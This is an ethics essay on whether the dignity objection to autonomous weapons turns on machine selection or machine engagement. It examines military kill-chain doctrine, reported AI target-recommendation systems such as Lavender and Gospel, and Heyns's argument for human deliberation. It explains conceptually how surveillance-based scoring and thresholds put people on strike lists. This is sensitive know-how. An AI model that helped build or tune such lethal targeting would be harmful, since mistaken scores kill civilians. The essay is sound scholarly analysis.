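# Whether the dignity objection to autonomous weapons turns on who decides or who kills

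## The two questions inside the dignity objection

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States began meeting regularly about such weapons in 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms, and campaigners want a ban. Some of their reasons are practical. Software may fail to tell a soldier from a civilian, and governments may go to war more readily when they risk no troops of their own. Campaigners also object on moral grounds that it violates human dignity for a machine to kill a human being. Much of the ethical writing on autonomous weapons centres on this claim, as Kahn (2022) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*.

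Killing a particular person takes two steps. Someone or something must pick him out as the person to attack (selection), and someone or something must then apply the force (engagement). "Killed by a machine" can mean that a machine selected this man and not his neighbour, or that a machine released the bomb. (Saying that a machine "chooses" or "decides" means only that its output settles the matter, and implies nothing about intentions.) An autonomous weapon performs both steps, so its critics seldom have to say which one offends dignity.

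Writers easily shift between asking who decides and asking who kills. Closer to Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, which traces the objection to the machine's lack of consciousness, finds it abhorrent that non-conscious beings can decide to kill conscious ones, and a few lines later asks what it is about robots that violates dignity when they kill. Campaigners tend to talk about deciding. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, collects several of their statements. Bonnie Docherty, for Human Rights Watch, objects to machines that make "determinations about when to take life away", and her colleague Steve Goose objects in nearly the same words. Even this wording is ambiguous, because a machine could decide when a person dies without deciding which person.

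In a much-quoted statement from *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013), Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn write that people "abandon the concept of human dignity" when they let a programmed machine "decide" to kill someone. They allow that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but in their view programming a robot or drone to kill people means treating a rational being "as if it were merely an object". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, reproduces the statement in a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

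The statement begins with deciding and ends with killing. The remark about accidents narrows it a little. A factory press that crushes a worker does not inflict this kind of indignity on him, so it is not enough that a machine caused the death; somebody must have meant the machine to kill. But a commander can mean a machine to kill a named man he has chosen himself, and the wording does not make clear whether that would be the same wrong.

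### A worth without a price

Human dignity, as the objection uses the term, is the worth every person has as a person, which forbids treating anyone as a mere object. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant argues that things have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas persons have an unconditional "inner worth". This worth comes from their autonomy, by which Kant means the capacity to recognise universal moral principles and act on them. A weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it runs without an operator.

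A victim cannot lose dignity in this sense. Violating it means treating a person as though he lacked a worth that he still has. Sharkey distinguishes it from social dignity, which humiliation can reduce. The objection does not condemn all killing in war. Its proponents assume that a soldier can kill an enemy without denying that the enemy is a person, and that something is lost when a machine takes the soldier's place.

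Pop points out that if dignity rests on our ability to make our own choices, then anything that kills us against our will violates it, whether an ordinary missile, an air strike or a robot. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) makes a similar complaint, that nobody has gone beyond strong assertion to show how the violation works. Pop also considers a different conception, taken from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, on which dignity is a high rank that all humans share. Force from any lower-ranking entity would then be an affront, so the wrong would depend on what kind of thing does the killing. This conception also implies that a virus violates the dignity of the patient it kills, which Pop finds hard to accept. She adds that opponents of autonomous weapons do not usually argue from rank.

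These critics ask what an autonomous weapon adds to a killing that an ordinary weapon does not. One candidate is that the machine selects the target, and another is that it engages the target.

Better engineering would not answer the dignity objection. Sharkey distinguishes arguments about what autonomous weapons can do from arguments about whether anyone should use them even if they did it well. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. An objection that machines do this badly would no longer hold once they did it as well as people. Sharkey doubts that they ever will, and thinks the arguments from poor performance are the stronger ones, but the legal scholar Christof Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro both hold that the weapons would be wrong even then. The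 dignity objection therefore has to apply even in the best possible case, in which the target is lawful, the evidence is sound and the weapon is accurate.

### Where selection ends and engagement begins

Armed forces divide an attack into more steps than philosophers do. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) sets out six steps for attacking targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. It colloquially calls this sequence the "kill chain". The *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) still lists the publication as current.

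1. Find. Sensors detect something that meets the commander's criteria, and staff nominate it as a potential target for further investigation.
2. Fix. Staff turn more sensors on it, confirm what and where it is, and identify it as worthy of engagement.
3. Track. Sensors keep the target in view. If they lose it, staff may have to repeat the fix, and possibly the find as well.
4. Target. Staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the likely collateral damage. They match a weapon to it and obtain approval to engage. This can be the longest step.
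5. Engage. Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the operator of the weapon, who attacks.
6. Assess. Staff compare the result with what they wanted, and may recommend a second attack.

Selection starts in the find step, becomes more definite in the fix step and is complete when someone gives approval in the target step. The engage step includes a last check on selection, confirming that the target is hostile, so only the attack itself counts as engagement. Tracking and assessment are part of neither selection nor engagement.

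The time between selection and engagement varies widely. Under the same doctrine, staff develop targets for planned strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. By contrast, an armed drone that detects its own target may complete the find and fix steps almost at once, and the target and engage steps may follow without a lengthy approval. Selection and engagement are then seconds apart, but they are still separate acts that different agents could perform.

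Authors differ on where selection ends and engagement begins. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, uses "selection" for locating and identifying an object and "engagement" for deciding whether the object is a viable target. Opposing machine engagement in this sense means opposing a machine's decision, whereas in the sense adopted above it means opposing a machine's use of force. Two people can therefore agree that "machines must not engage human beings" while objecting to different things.

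### Weapons that select and software that recommends

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) give the fullest recent comparison of the relevant technologies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. In their account, an autonomous weapon works from a target profile, the set of measurable features that it treats as marking a target. People decide beforehand what type of target the weapon may attack. The weapon's sensors and software then apply that decision to what they detect, and so select a particular object or person. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines.

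A recommendation system is software that proposes targets to humans, who decide whether to attack. It is one kind of military decision support system; others filter intelligence or forecast enemy movements. A nomination is an output that names a particular person as a possible target. Approval is the human act that turns a nomination into an authorised target. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision, while a decision support system helps a human make one.

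A single weapon can either select targets for a human to engage or both select and engage them itself. The American Patriot missile system detects and selects its target in either of two modes. In manual mode a human operator engages the target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system does. The Patriot is an air-defence system, so nobody's dignity is directly in question when it selects a missile, but it shows that an operator can change who engages a target without changing how the target is selected.

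*Warfare* describes the opposite split, a self-aiming rifle for which a human must select the target but which may then determine when to fire. The entry classes this rifle as an "on-the-loop" system, meaning one that does some things on its own while a human can always intervene. "In-the-loop" systems do nothing without a human, and "out-of-the-loop" systems, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. These popular terms indicate how much control a human retains, but not whether the human controls the choice of target or the shot, a distinction needed to assess the dignity objection.

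### One man, four strikes

Separating the two steps gives four arrangements, which one invented case can illustrate. A man commands a mortar team for an armed group, which makes him a lawful target. The evidence consists of his phone's movements, his call records and some drone footage. A bomb kills him in a farmhouse and harms nobody else. These facts stay the same in all four arrangements. He suffers equally in each and never learns which one was used.

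Any bomb is a kind of machine, and it kills after leaving human hands. "A human kills" therefore means that a person, here a pilot, releases the bomb on its target, while "a machine kills" means that software releases it and no human acts at that moment.

| Arrangement | How the mortar commander dies | If a machine must not choose the person | If a machine must not carry out the killing |
|---|---|---|---|
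| Human chooses, human kills | An analyst studies the evidence and singles him out. A pilot releases the bomb. | No violation | No violation |
| Machine chooses, human kills | Software nominates him from the same evidence. An officer approves, and a pilot releases the bomb. | Violation | No violation |
| Human chooses, machine kills | An analyst singles him out. An uncrewed aircraft locates him and releases the bomb. | No violation | Violation |
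| Machine chooses, machine kills | Software matches him to a target profile from the same evidence, and an uncrewed aircraft releases the bomb. | Violation | Violation |

On either reading, an ordinary air strike raises no dignity objection and a fully autonomous one does. The readings differ only when a human and a machine share the work. This partly explains why the ambiguity has lasted. As long as the debate is about fully autonomous weapons, both readings support the same ban, and nobody has to choose between them.

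A critic could also combine the readings. If either machine selection or machine engagement is enough to violate dignity, every arrangement except the ordinary air strike does so. If a violation requires both, only the fully autonomous strike violates dignity, and a critic can condemn autonomous weapons without reserve yet have no dignity objection to software that nominates people for human pilots to bomb.

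The table counts the machine as choosing the nominated man because its output singled him out from everyone else in the data, but an officer had to approve the nomination and could have refused. If the officer's approval amounts to a fresh choice of this man, then a human chose him, and the reading that forbids machine selection gives no grounds for objection. If the approval is a formality, the objection applies in full, even though one person signed the order and another dropped the bomb. Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, has made this the most contested of the four arrangements.

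The United States also uses AI for rapid targeting. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Task & Purpose, 2026) cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that American forces used AI in recent operations against Iran to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is roughly one target every three minutes, though the figure doesn't show how many of the targets were people or what the software contributed to each strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Critics who object only to a machine releasing the bomb can accept this kind of support, but those who object to a machine choosing whom to kill would first want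 to know what the approving officer did in those three minutes.

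## How a recommendation system picks out a person

By the time a name reaches the officer who approves nominations, software has compared that person with thousands or even millions of others. The software uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The example here is again the mortar commander who died in the farmhouse, with invented scores.

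### From known fighters to a list of names

Analysts start with labelled examples, people they already believe to be fighters. They also choose the features the software will use, which are traits that surveillance can measure for everyone, such as which numbers a phone calls, where it spends the night and how often its owner replaces it. A training program then finds combinations of features that are common among the people labelled as fighters and rare in the rest of the population, and stores the result as a formula. Analysts do not need to know in advance which combinations matter, and they may be unable to explain afterwards why the formula gives weight to some and not others.

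The formula gives every person a score. The mortar commander's phone has called two known fighters and moved at night between firing positions, and he scores 83 out of 100. His neighbour, a plumber who repairs pumps for the group and often calls its members, scores 77. If *x* stands for a person's features and *f* for the formula, the person's score is *f*(*x*), and the software nominates anyone whose score is at or above the threshold *t*, so that *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*. With *t* at 80, it nominates only the commander. An officer then checks each nomination. If the officer approves it, others locate the man, choose a weapon, estimate how many civilians will die with him and carry out the strike.

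People supply the labelled examples, decide what data to collect, set the threshold and fix how many civilian deaths they will accept. These choices are important, but they are general, and nobody has to think of the commander or the plumber to make them. Suppose the list runs short and an officer lowers the threshold from 80 to 75. He knows that the list will grow, and perhaps by how many names, but he need never have heard of the plumber, who is now on it. The formula's output separates the plumber from a shopkeeper who scored 74 and stays off the list. This sorting of individuals is the machine's part in selection, and a target profile plays a similar role in an autonomous weapon.

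Scoring of this kind is older than the war in Gaza. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly processed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to find couriers for terrorist organisations. It gave everyone it covered a score, high for suspected couriers and low for civilians. The scores informed drone strikes and other operations, though Skynet was probably only part of how the United States identified targets.

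### Lavender, as +972 Magazine described it

*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), published in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, gave the first detailed public account of such a system being used in Gaza. Abraham drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. He identifies them at most by an initial.

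By their account, the process began with a human decision about whom the army could target. In earlier wars the army reserved the category of "human target" for senior operatives, whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check the evidence on each of them, which was feasible while the list ran to a few dozen. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior ones, so the army turned to Lavender to find them.

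| Step | What people settled | What software produced |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Which people counted as known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad | A set of features typical of them |
| Score | Which surveillance data to use | A rating from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza |
| Threshold | How high a rating made someone a target | A list of the people above that rating, some 37,000 at its peak |
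| Check | Whether the marked person was male | Nothing new |
| Location | Whom to track | An alert when a tracked person came home |
| Strike | The weapon, and how many civilians could die | An estimate of how many civilians were in the house |

The choice of examples affected who ended up on the list. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He did not consider these people militants. A formula trained on civil defence workers' calls will give high scores to other civilians who make similar calls. Sources also said that Lavender had marked militants' relatives, residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people whose phone had once belonged to one.

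Abraham's evidence about the features is less direct because he takes his examples from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published under a pen name. The book does not mention Lavender, but it explains how to build a similar "target machine". Its examples of features that can raise a person's rating include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The commander expects humans to pick the features at first and the machine to find more later.

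B., a senior officer who had used the system, told Abraham that the number of people marked kept shifting with "where you set the bar" for counting someone as a Hamas operative. B.'s superiors shouted for more targets, and on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army attacked people with lower ratings. When the army defined an operative more broadly, police officers and civil defence personnel appeared on the list, which is the plumber's case on a large scale.

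Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that 90 per cent had been identified correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. For junior targets, the sources said, the only check left was whether the person was male, since the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks. B., who could tell this from a voice, spent about 20 seconds on each person, checked dozens a day, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

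Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that in war nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept the errors. B. trusted the statistics more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine "did it coldly", and that made it easier.

Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Software therefore helped determine both which man died and when. Human choices at this stage could be as sweeping as the choice of a threshold. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the pace of attacks had dropped. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.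 B. said the limit went up and down, at one point falling to five.

### What the figures can bear

Four of the six sources said that about 37,000 people were marked at the peak, or about one in 62 of Gaza's population of 2.3 million. This is a count of names, not deaths. It is much less clear how many of these people the air force attacked; B. spoke of "thousands".

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. This figure is rough because it applies an error rate from one list to the peak size of a list that kept changing. Officers checked the sample before the system entered general use, and the threshold changed afterwards. A lower threshold admits people who resemble the known operatives less, so the share of mistakes probably rose as the list grew. The sample was also fairly small. If it contained 300 people, the true number of errors among 37,000 could, by chance alone, be between about 2,400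 and 5,000.

It is also unclear what counted as an error. Officers checked whether the people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, yet Abraham describes the remaining tenth as people outside its military wing. A policeman on Hamas's payroll is affiliated with Hamas but does not belong to the military wing. If the officers counted men like him as correct identifications, more than a tenth of the people on the list were outside the military wing.

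The 20-second figure comes only from B., who was describing his own work. If all 37,000 checks took that long, the list would take about 206 hours. One officer working eight-hour shifts could finish in 26 days, and ten officers in three. If each check took an hour, the list would take 4,625 shifts.

Checking the target's sex also removes very few of the mistakes. It catches cases where a woman is using an operative's phone, but B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when an operative gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the check misses all of these. The officer could stop a strike, but only for a reason that had little to do with why the software had marked the man. This leaves open whether approving a strike on these terms counts as a decision.

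### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejects this description. In its reply to +972, it denied using AI to incriminate anyone and said its officers have "auxiliary tools". It said an analyst must always examine independently whether a target is legitimate.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) gives its fullest account of Lavender on a web page first posted in June 2024 and revised in October 2026. It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack, and that a person's presence in it can't be the sole basis for treating him as a target. By its account, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether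 to strike. The IDF also says its procedures require a separate estimate of civilian harm for every strike, which contradicts the fixed allowances that Abraham's sources described. It calls the claim that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false".

The dispute is therefore partly about which arrangement Lavender belongs to. If the military is right, a human analyst chooses the target with the help of a well-organised database. If Abraham's sources are right, in the first weeks of the war Lavender's rating determined which junior operatives were targeted, and the officer listened to the target's voice.

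Some of the military's other statements fit the second version better. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military as saying that it used AI to select many of its targets in real time, though this concerned Gospel, which proposes buildings. In a 2023 lecture, which Abraham also obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his team ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". The IDF's web page mentions neither ratings nor a threshold. The lecture shows that the military had built a system that worked this way, though it may not have been Lavender.

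The official account is most reliable as a description of the rules, but it cannot show what officers did under pressure in October 2023. Abraham's six witnesses cannot establish how the whole army worked. Neither Fortune (2024) nor the Guardian independently confirms +972's account. Fortune relayed it a day later, and +972 had shared the officers' testimony with the Guardian. Academic papers repeat the main details, but Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, acknowledge that what they know of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. The rating scale, the error rate, the 20 seconds and the check for sex remain unconfirmed.

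Some evidence supports the broader claim that software helps to classify people. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) lists four digital tools that Israel uses, one of which helps to determine whether a person is a civilian or a combatant. In the accompanying questions and answers, Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald reprinted, an Israeli intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems, which implies that the systems make recommendations.

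The reported shortcut dates from early in the war, and there is no comparable testimony about how officers used Lavender in 2025 or 2026. The IDF's revised page still describes Lavender and Gospel in the present tense and says the military intends to keep using such technology.

### Systems that propose buildings and systems that sort information

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picks out places in roughly the way Lavender reportedly picks out people. The IDF says it combines data from many sources and suggests physical objects that may have a military connection, which an analyst must then investigate. The military first used it in operations in 2021. An earlier +972 investigation, which The Conversation summarises, described it as generating targets "almost automatically". The two accounts again differ over how much the analyst does, but they agree that the output is a building or another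 object.

Project Maven, an American programme, began in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than people could watch. By 2019 American drones had recorded more than 4 million hours of it. Maven's software recognises objects in this footage, and has since added other sources, including infrared sensors and location data. As Nadibaidze and colleagues describe it, the Maven Smart System brings these together on one screen, where yellow boxes mark potential targets such as ships or military bases and blue boxes mark places forces must not strike. Officers then decide what to do. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of the American command for the Middle East, said Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She stressed that humans double-checked its recommendations and that it did not decide whether to strike.

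In 2024 the Pentagon's digital and AI office ran Maven with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. The head of that office made the 2026 declaration about 2,000 targets in Iran. This doesn't establish that Maven proposed those targets, or that any of them were individual people.

Wood and colleagues separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and place Lavender and Gospel in the second group. This division is too coarse for the dignity objection, because a nominated target may be a bridge. The objection depends on whether the output singles out a particular person to attack, as Lavender's reported list does. If Gospel suggests a workshop, it singles out no one, even if the strike kills everyone inside, because the output contains nothing about them.

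The same is true of the families in the houses that the army bombed to kill men on Lavender's list. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. The software had picked out the operative, but no human or machine had picked out the civilians, whose deaths fell under a general allowance. An objection to machines choosing whom to kill applies to only one of those eleven deaths, and whatever was wrong with killing the civilians needs a different explanation.

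It is not always clear whether a system has picked out a person or an object. Gospel might propose a house because a militant lives there, and anyone who approves that target also approves an attack on him. The reported examples from Maven are ships and bases, but if its software drew a yellow box around a man walking across a field, it would single out a particular person even if nobody knew his name.

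Software can also influence who is chosen without nominating anyone. The IDF says its tools direct analysts to the information most likely to be relevant. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its results can incline people to accept them, even when a human formally makes every decision. If an analyst opens only the files that the software ranks highest, he will never consider the people further down, even if he spends a whole day on each file and rejects half of them.

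## Heyns: a human must consider each decision to kill

An analyst who opens only the files that software ranks highest may still think hard about each man he approves for attack. Whether he does matters a great deal in the argument of Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who served as the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings. In that post, he asked states to pause work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed how to deal with them (Heyns, 2013, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*). He developed the argument in a 2016 book chapter and a 2017 journal article.

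Heyns writes about autonomous weapons and says almost nothing about software that nominates people as targets for officers to approve. The closest case in the 2013 report is Taranis, a British drone prototype that could search for and identify enemies by itself but could attack only when mission command authorised it. Heyns lists it without assessing it. His argument nevertheless implies that such systems should be judged by whether someone considered, before the attack, if killing that particular person was warranted.

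### Whether machines can, and whether they should

In his 2017 article *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns asks two questions. One, "Can they do it?", is whether autonomous weapons can follow the law of armed conflict at least as well as people do. He does not require perfection, since he thinks human compliance is "appallingly low". He imagines experts looking at the results of many attacks and trying to tell which targets a machine had picked. Machines pass if they consistently do at least as well as humans. Heyns expects them to have trouble recognising a soldier who is surrendering, and more trouble weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, but he also expects them to improve.

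Heyns asks "Should they do it?" on the assumption that autonomous weapons are technically competent. Even if the bomb hits a lawful target, he asks whether it still matters that an algorithm determined the attack. His question covers enemy fighters as well as civilians. In 2013 he called it overriding, meaning that if the weapons should not do it, technical competence cannot make them acceptable. The mortar commander in the farmhouse is one such case.

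Heyns accepts that a ban might then lead to more deaths. He replies that human rights law already forbids torture and limits mass surveillance, even when they would save lives. Drawing on African human rights law, he argues that the law protects a "dignified life", which involves more than survival. This reply works only if killing by machine, like torture, is wrong however useful it is, so Heyns still has to show what is wrong with it.

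### The argument in six steps

Heyns does not set out his reasoning as a list, but the three works together support this one.

1. Each person is separate and irreplaceable, so every decision to kill crosses a new threshold, however many such decisions came before it.
2. Crossing it is acceptable only if a human being considers whether force is necessary in the particular case and takes responsibility for the death.
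3. A decision that people make in advance, about hypothetical cases, does not meet this demand.
4. A machine cannot meet it either, because it has no understanding of what it means to take a life.
5. With a fully autonomous weapon, people decide only in advance, when they program and activate it. The machine then determines when to attack and whom.
6. Nobody, therefore, considers the particular case. The killing is arbitrary, which violates the right to life, and it treats the person as an object, which violates his dignity.

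Heyns already demands human responsibility in the 2013 report, where he says that somebody has to "internalize" the cost of each life lost. The fifth step is clearest in the chapter. Heyns (2016) writes in *Autonomous weapons systems* that drones let people be physically absent from the battlefield, and that autonomous weapons let them be "psychologically absent" as well. The first and third steps come from the 2017 article.

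Heyns objects to a computer making the decision to kill. In a note to the 2017 article, he writes that a rocket kills in the same way whether a human or a computer launches it, and that the difference lies in who decided to launch it. He made the same distinction in a May 2013 statement, which Lawfare reprinted, saying that a human still decides to use lethal force with a drone, whereas an autonomous robot's computers "decide who should be targeted".

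One passage in the article raises a different objection. A soldier on the battlefield often risks his own life, and Heyns writes that "it could be argued" that people may impose such a risk on others only while they share it. This argument would also count against every drone pilot, and against a bomber crew whose enemy has no air defences. Heyns's conclusion does not depend on it, since he accepts weapons that remain under meaningful human control.

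It is not obvious why this lack of thought should turn a person into an object. Heyns says that an autonomous weapon makes one person's death indistinguishable from the deaths of all the others who come within its range. Kant's contrast between price and worth helps explain why this matters. A forester can order his crew to fell every tree with a certain blight without looking at each one, and he overlooks nothing important, because one blighted tree is much like another. An army that treats people this way acts as though they too were interchangeable. This partly answers the complaint that critics of autonomous weapons assert that machines violate dignity without showing how.

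The charge that autonomous weapons reduce people to objects depends on the charge that no human deliberates over the decision to kill. Heyns himself says that the problem disappears where humans have meaningful control over that decision. He is less convincing when he says that autonomous weapons reduce bystanders to objects even more clearly than they do targets. A human officer who accepts that a bomb will kill ten civilians usually knows nothing about them either.

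The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticisms Sharkey reports, doubts that a machine demeans people simply by killing them. He thinks the dread of such weapons could violate the dignity of civilians, but Sharkey points out that people dread drones and missiles too. Birnbacher sees less of a problem for soldiers, who know what war involves and may have had the chance to opt out. But Heyns's argument does not depend on anyone feeling demeaned. On his view, the army wronged the mortar commander if nobody thought about his case, even though he never learns how it chose him.

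### Why a decision in advance is not enough

Heyns's argument depends heavily on the third step, since people do write the software and set the rules for an autonomous weapon. He supports this step by comparing such weapons to the mandatory death penalty. Some legislatures have required judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, and Heyns describes a widespread view that this violates the right to life. He says that if the death penalty is acceptable at all, a judge must decide in the particular case that no other punishment will do.

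The comparison works well because legislators may deliberate over a bill for months, but they cannot know or consider the circumstances of a defendant who comes to court ten years later. Someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon is in much the same position.

The death-penalty comparison also shows what Heyns should mean by "arbitrary". A defender of autonomous weapons can say that computers are less arbitrary than people because they treat like cases alike. Heyns answers that war rarely presents the same case twice, and that machines that learn may come to behave differently from one another. The comparison gives him a simpler answer. A mandatory death sentence also treats like cases alike, and people object to it because it falls on everyone in the class regardless of anything else about them. A killing can be arbitrary in this sense even if the rule behind it never varies.

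Two other comparisons help Heyns less. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a law that allowed the defence minister to have a civilian airliner shot down if terrorists were using it as a weapon, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board. Heyns objects that the legislature was deciding in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a category of people could be killed. But the minister would have decided on the day, about a real aircraft. The ruling suggests that a human decision in the concrete case may not be enough to respect dignity, whereas Heyns argues that such a decision is necessary.

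The "ticking bomb" thought experiment, in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb in time, has the same defect. Heyns objects that it requires judging an emergency that has not happened. But he would also reject torture in a real emergency, however carefully the interrogator had considered it. Only the mandatory death sentence isolates what he thinks is missing, because someone who accepts capital punishment can object to an automatic sentence but accept the same execution when a judge has chosen it.

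### Lawful, and also warranted

Heyns says that, at present, an attack must be lawful and a human being must also find it necessary and warranted in the particular case. An autonomous weapon would remove that human judgement and attack wherever the law allowed. A commander may hold back from a lawful attack because the enemy unit may be about to surrender, because the target's death may gain nothing, or out of mercy, which Heyns discusses at length.

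Heyns requires someone to take the time, apply his or her mind and "sign off" on the conclusion that force is really necessary, as far as possible, in the particular case. This deliberation must happen somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but it need not precede every release of force. For example, a commander could decide, after consideration, to attack a mortar position and let a computer time the shells. In 2013 he was even more cautious, objecting that delegation to machines rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". This seems to allow for emergencies in which nobody has time to think.

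Heyns also has no objection to help from machines. He finds it unthinkable that a computer should pass a death sentence, even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's. But he says judges "can and should" use computers to inform their decisions, provided the judges make the value judgements themselves. By the same reasoning, an officer may read a nomination and its supporting evidence, then decide.

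The parallel is inexact because a judge who consults a computer already has a defendant in front of him, whereas a recommendation system determines whose file reaches the officer. It is more like software that recommends whom the police should arrest. Using such software may be a bad way to run a police force, but a judge can still give the people they arrest a proper hearing. Heyns asks that a human consider the person the army is about to kill, and his argument is no objection to how that person first came to the army's attention.

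In the 2017 article, Heyns suggests that humans might keep meaningful control even if they only wrote the original program, as long as people could override what the machine determined. This is hard to reconcile with the death-penalty comparison, because a president's power to pardon does not make a sentence any less mandatory for the judge. A supervisor who doesn't intervene may have considered the case and agreed with the machine, or may not have been paying attention.

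Heyns insists that the power to override must be real. The 2013 report says it might not be, because the machine may act too quickly or the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind its decision. Heyns says that humans are then out of the loop in fact, and he would class the machine as an autonomous weapon. He has in mind a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it. When software only nominates targets, an attack follows only if somebody approves it, but an officer who cannot find out why the software picked a man is no better informed than the supervisor Heyns describes.

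### The mortar commander's nomination

The mortar commander scores 83, the software nominates him, and an officer approves. On Heyns's account, whether anyone has violated the commander's dignity depends on what the officer did before approving.

Suppose the officer reads the call records, watches the drone footage, and asks whether the commander still matters to the fighting and whether a patrol could capture him. If she concludes that the strike is warranted, a human has found the attack both lawful and warranted, and the software has done no more than Heyns lets it do for a judge. If she instead listens to a recording for 20 seconds, hears a male voice and approves the strike, nobody has asked whether this killing is warranted. The commander is a lawful target, but she has hardly established that either.

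However, the length of the check is a poor guide to whether an officer has considered the decision to kill. One officer might spend an hour carefully confirming that the man commands a mortar team, then approve the attack because his orders are to approve every confirmed fighter. He has checked whether the attack is lawful but has never asked whether it is warranted. Another officer might have been under this man's mortar fire for a month and thought about him every day. When the man's name appears, she needs only 20 seconds because she has already considered whether killing him is warranted.

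On Heyns's argument, then, machine selection is not wrong in itself. The software singled out the mortar commander in all of these versions, yet the verdict changes from one to the next. His position is narrower than the view that a machine must never choose the person, since on that view even the officer who studied the evidence and asked about capture acted wrongly. For Heyns, the wrong occurs when no human decides that this man should die, which a recommendation system makes easy but not inevitable.

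Heyns makes an allowance for cases in which deliberation is not feasible, but it does little to excuse the officer with the recording. A crew under fire may have no time to think, but the mortar commander is asleep in a farmhouse and the army can choose which night to attack. If the officer has only 20 seconds because hundreds of other names are waiting, the army caused the shortage of time by putting so many names on the list. It could have raised the threshold or assigned more officers.

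### Attack everyone who scores 80 or more

Some armies might replace the approvals with a standing permission to attack anyone whose score reaches 80. Such a permission looks much like a mandatory death sentence. In both cases, people in authority define a class without knowing who will fall into it, and make death the consequence of belonging to it. Heyns's objection to generic decisions applies to both, even if the people who set the threshold thought about it carefully.

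The standing permission is in one way worse than a mandatory sentence. With a mandatory sentence, only the choice of punishment is automatic. Before the judge imposes it, witnesses have testified, a lawyer has answered them, and a judge or jury has found that this particular defendant committed the crime. With the standing permission, a formula also determines whether the person belongs to the class.

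There is also a difference that favours the army. An officer who is permitted, not ordered, to attack everyone above 80 may leave some of them alone. But if superiors press for more targets, as +972 reported of Lavender, and nobody ever spares a man whom the permission covers, the permission works much as an order would.

The prisoner also differs from the fighter because he is already in custody and the state can keep him there, so a judge always has an alternative to killing him. The mortar commander will probably fire again tomorrow. Many of the things a judge might weigh, such as remorse or a hard childhood, have little bearing on whether to attack him tonight. The officer has fewer questions to consider than the judge, mainly whether the attack is worth making and whether something less than killing would be enough.

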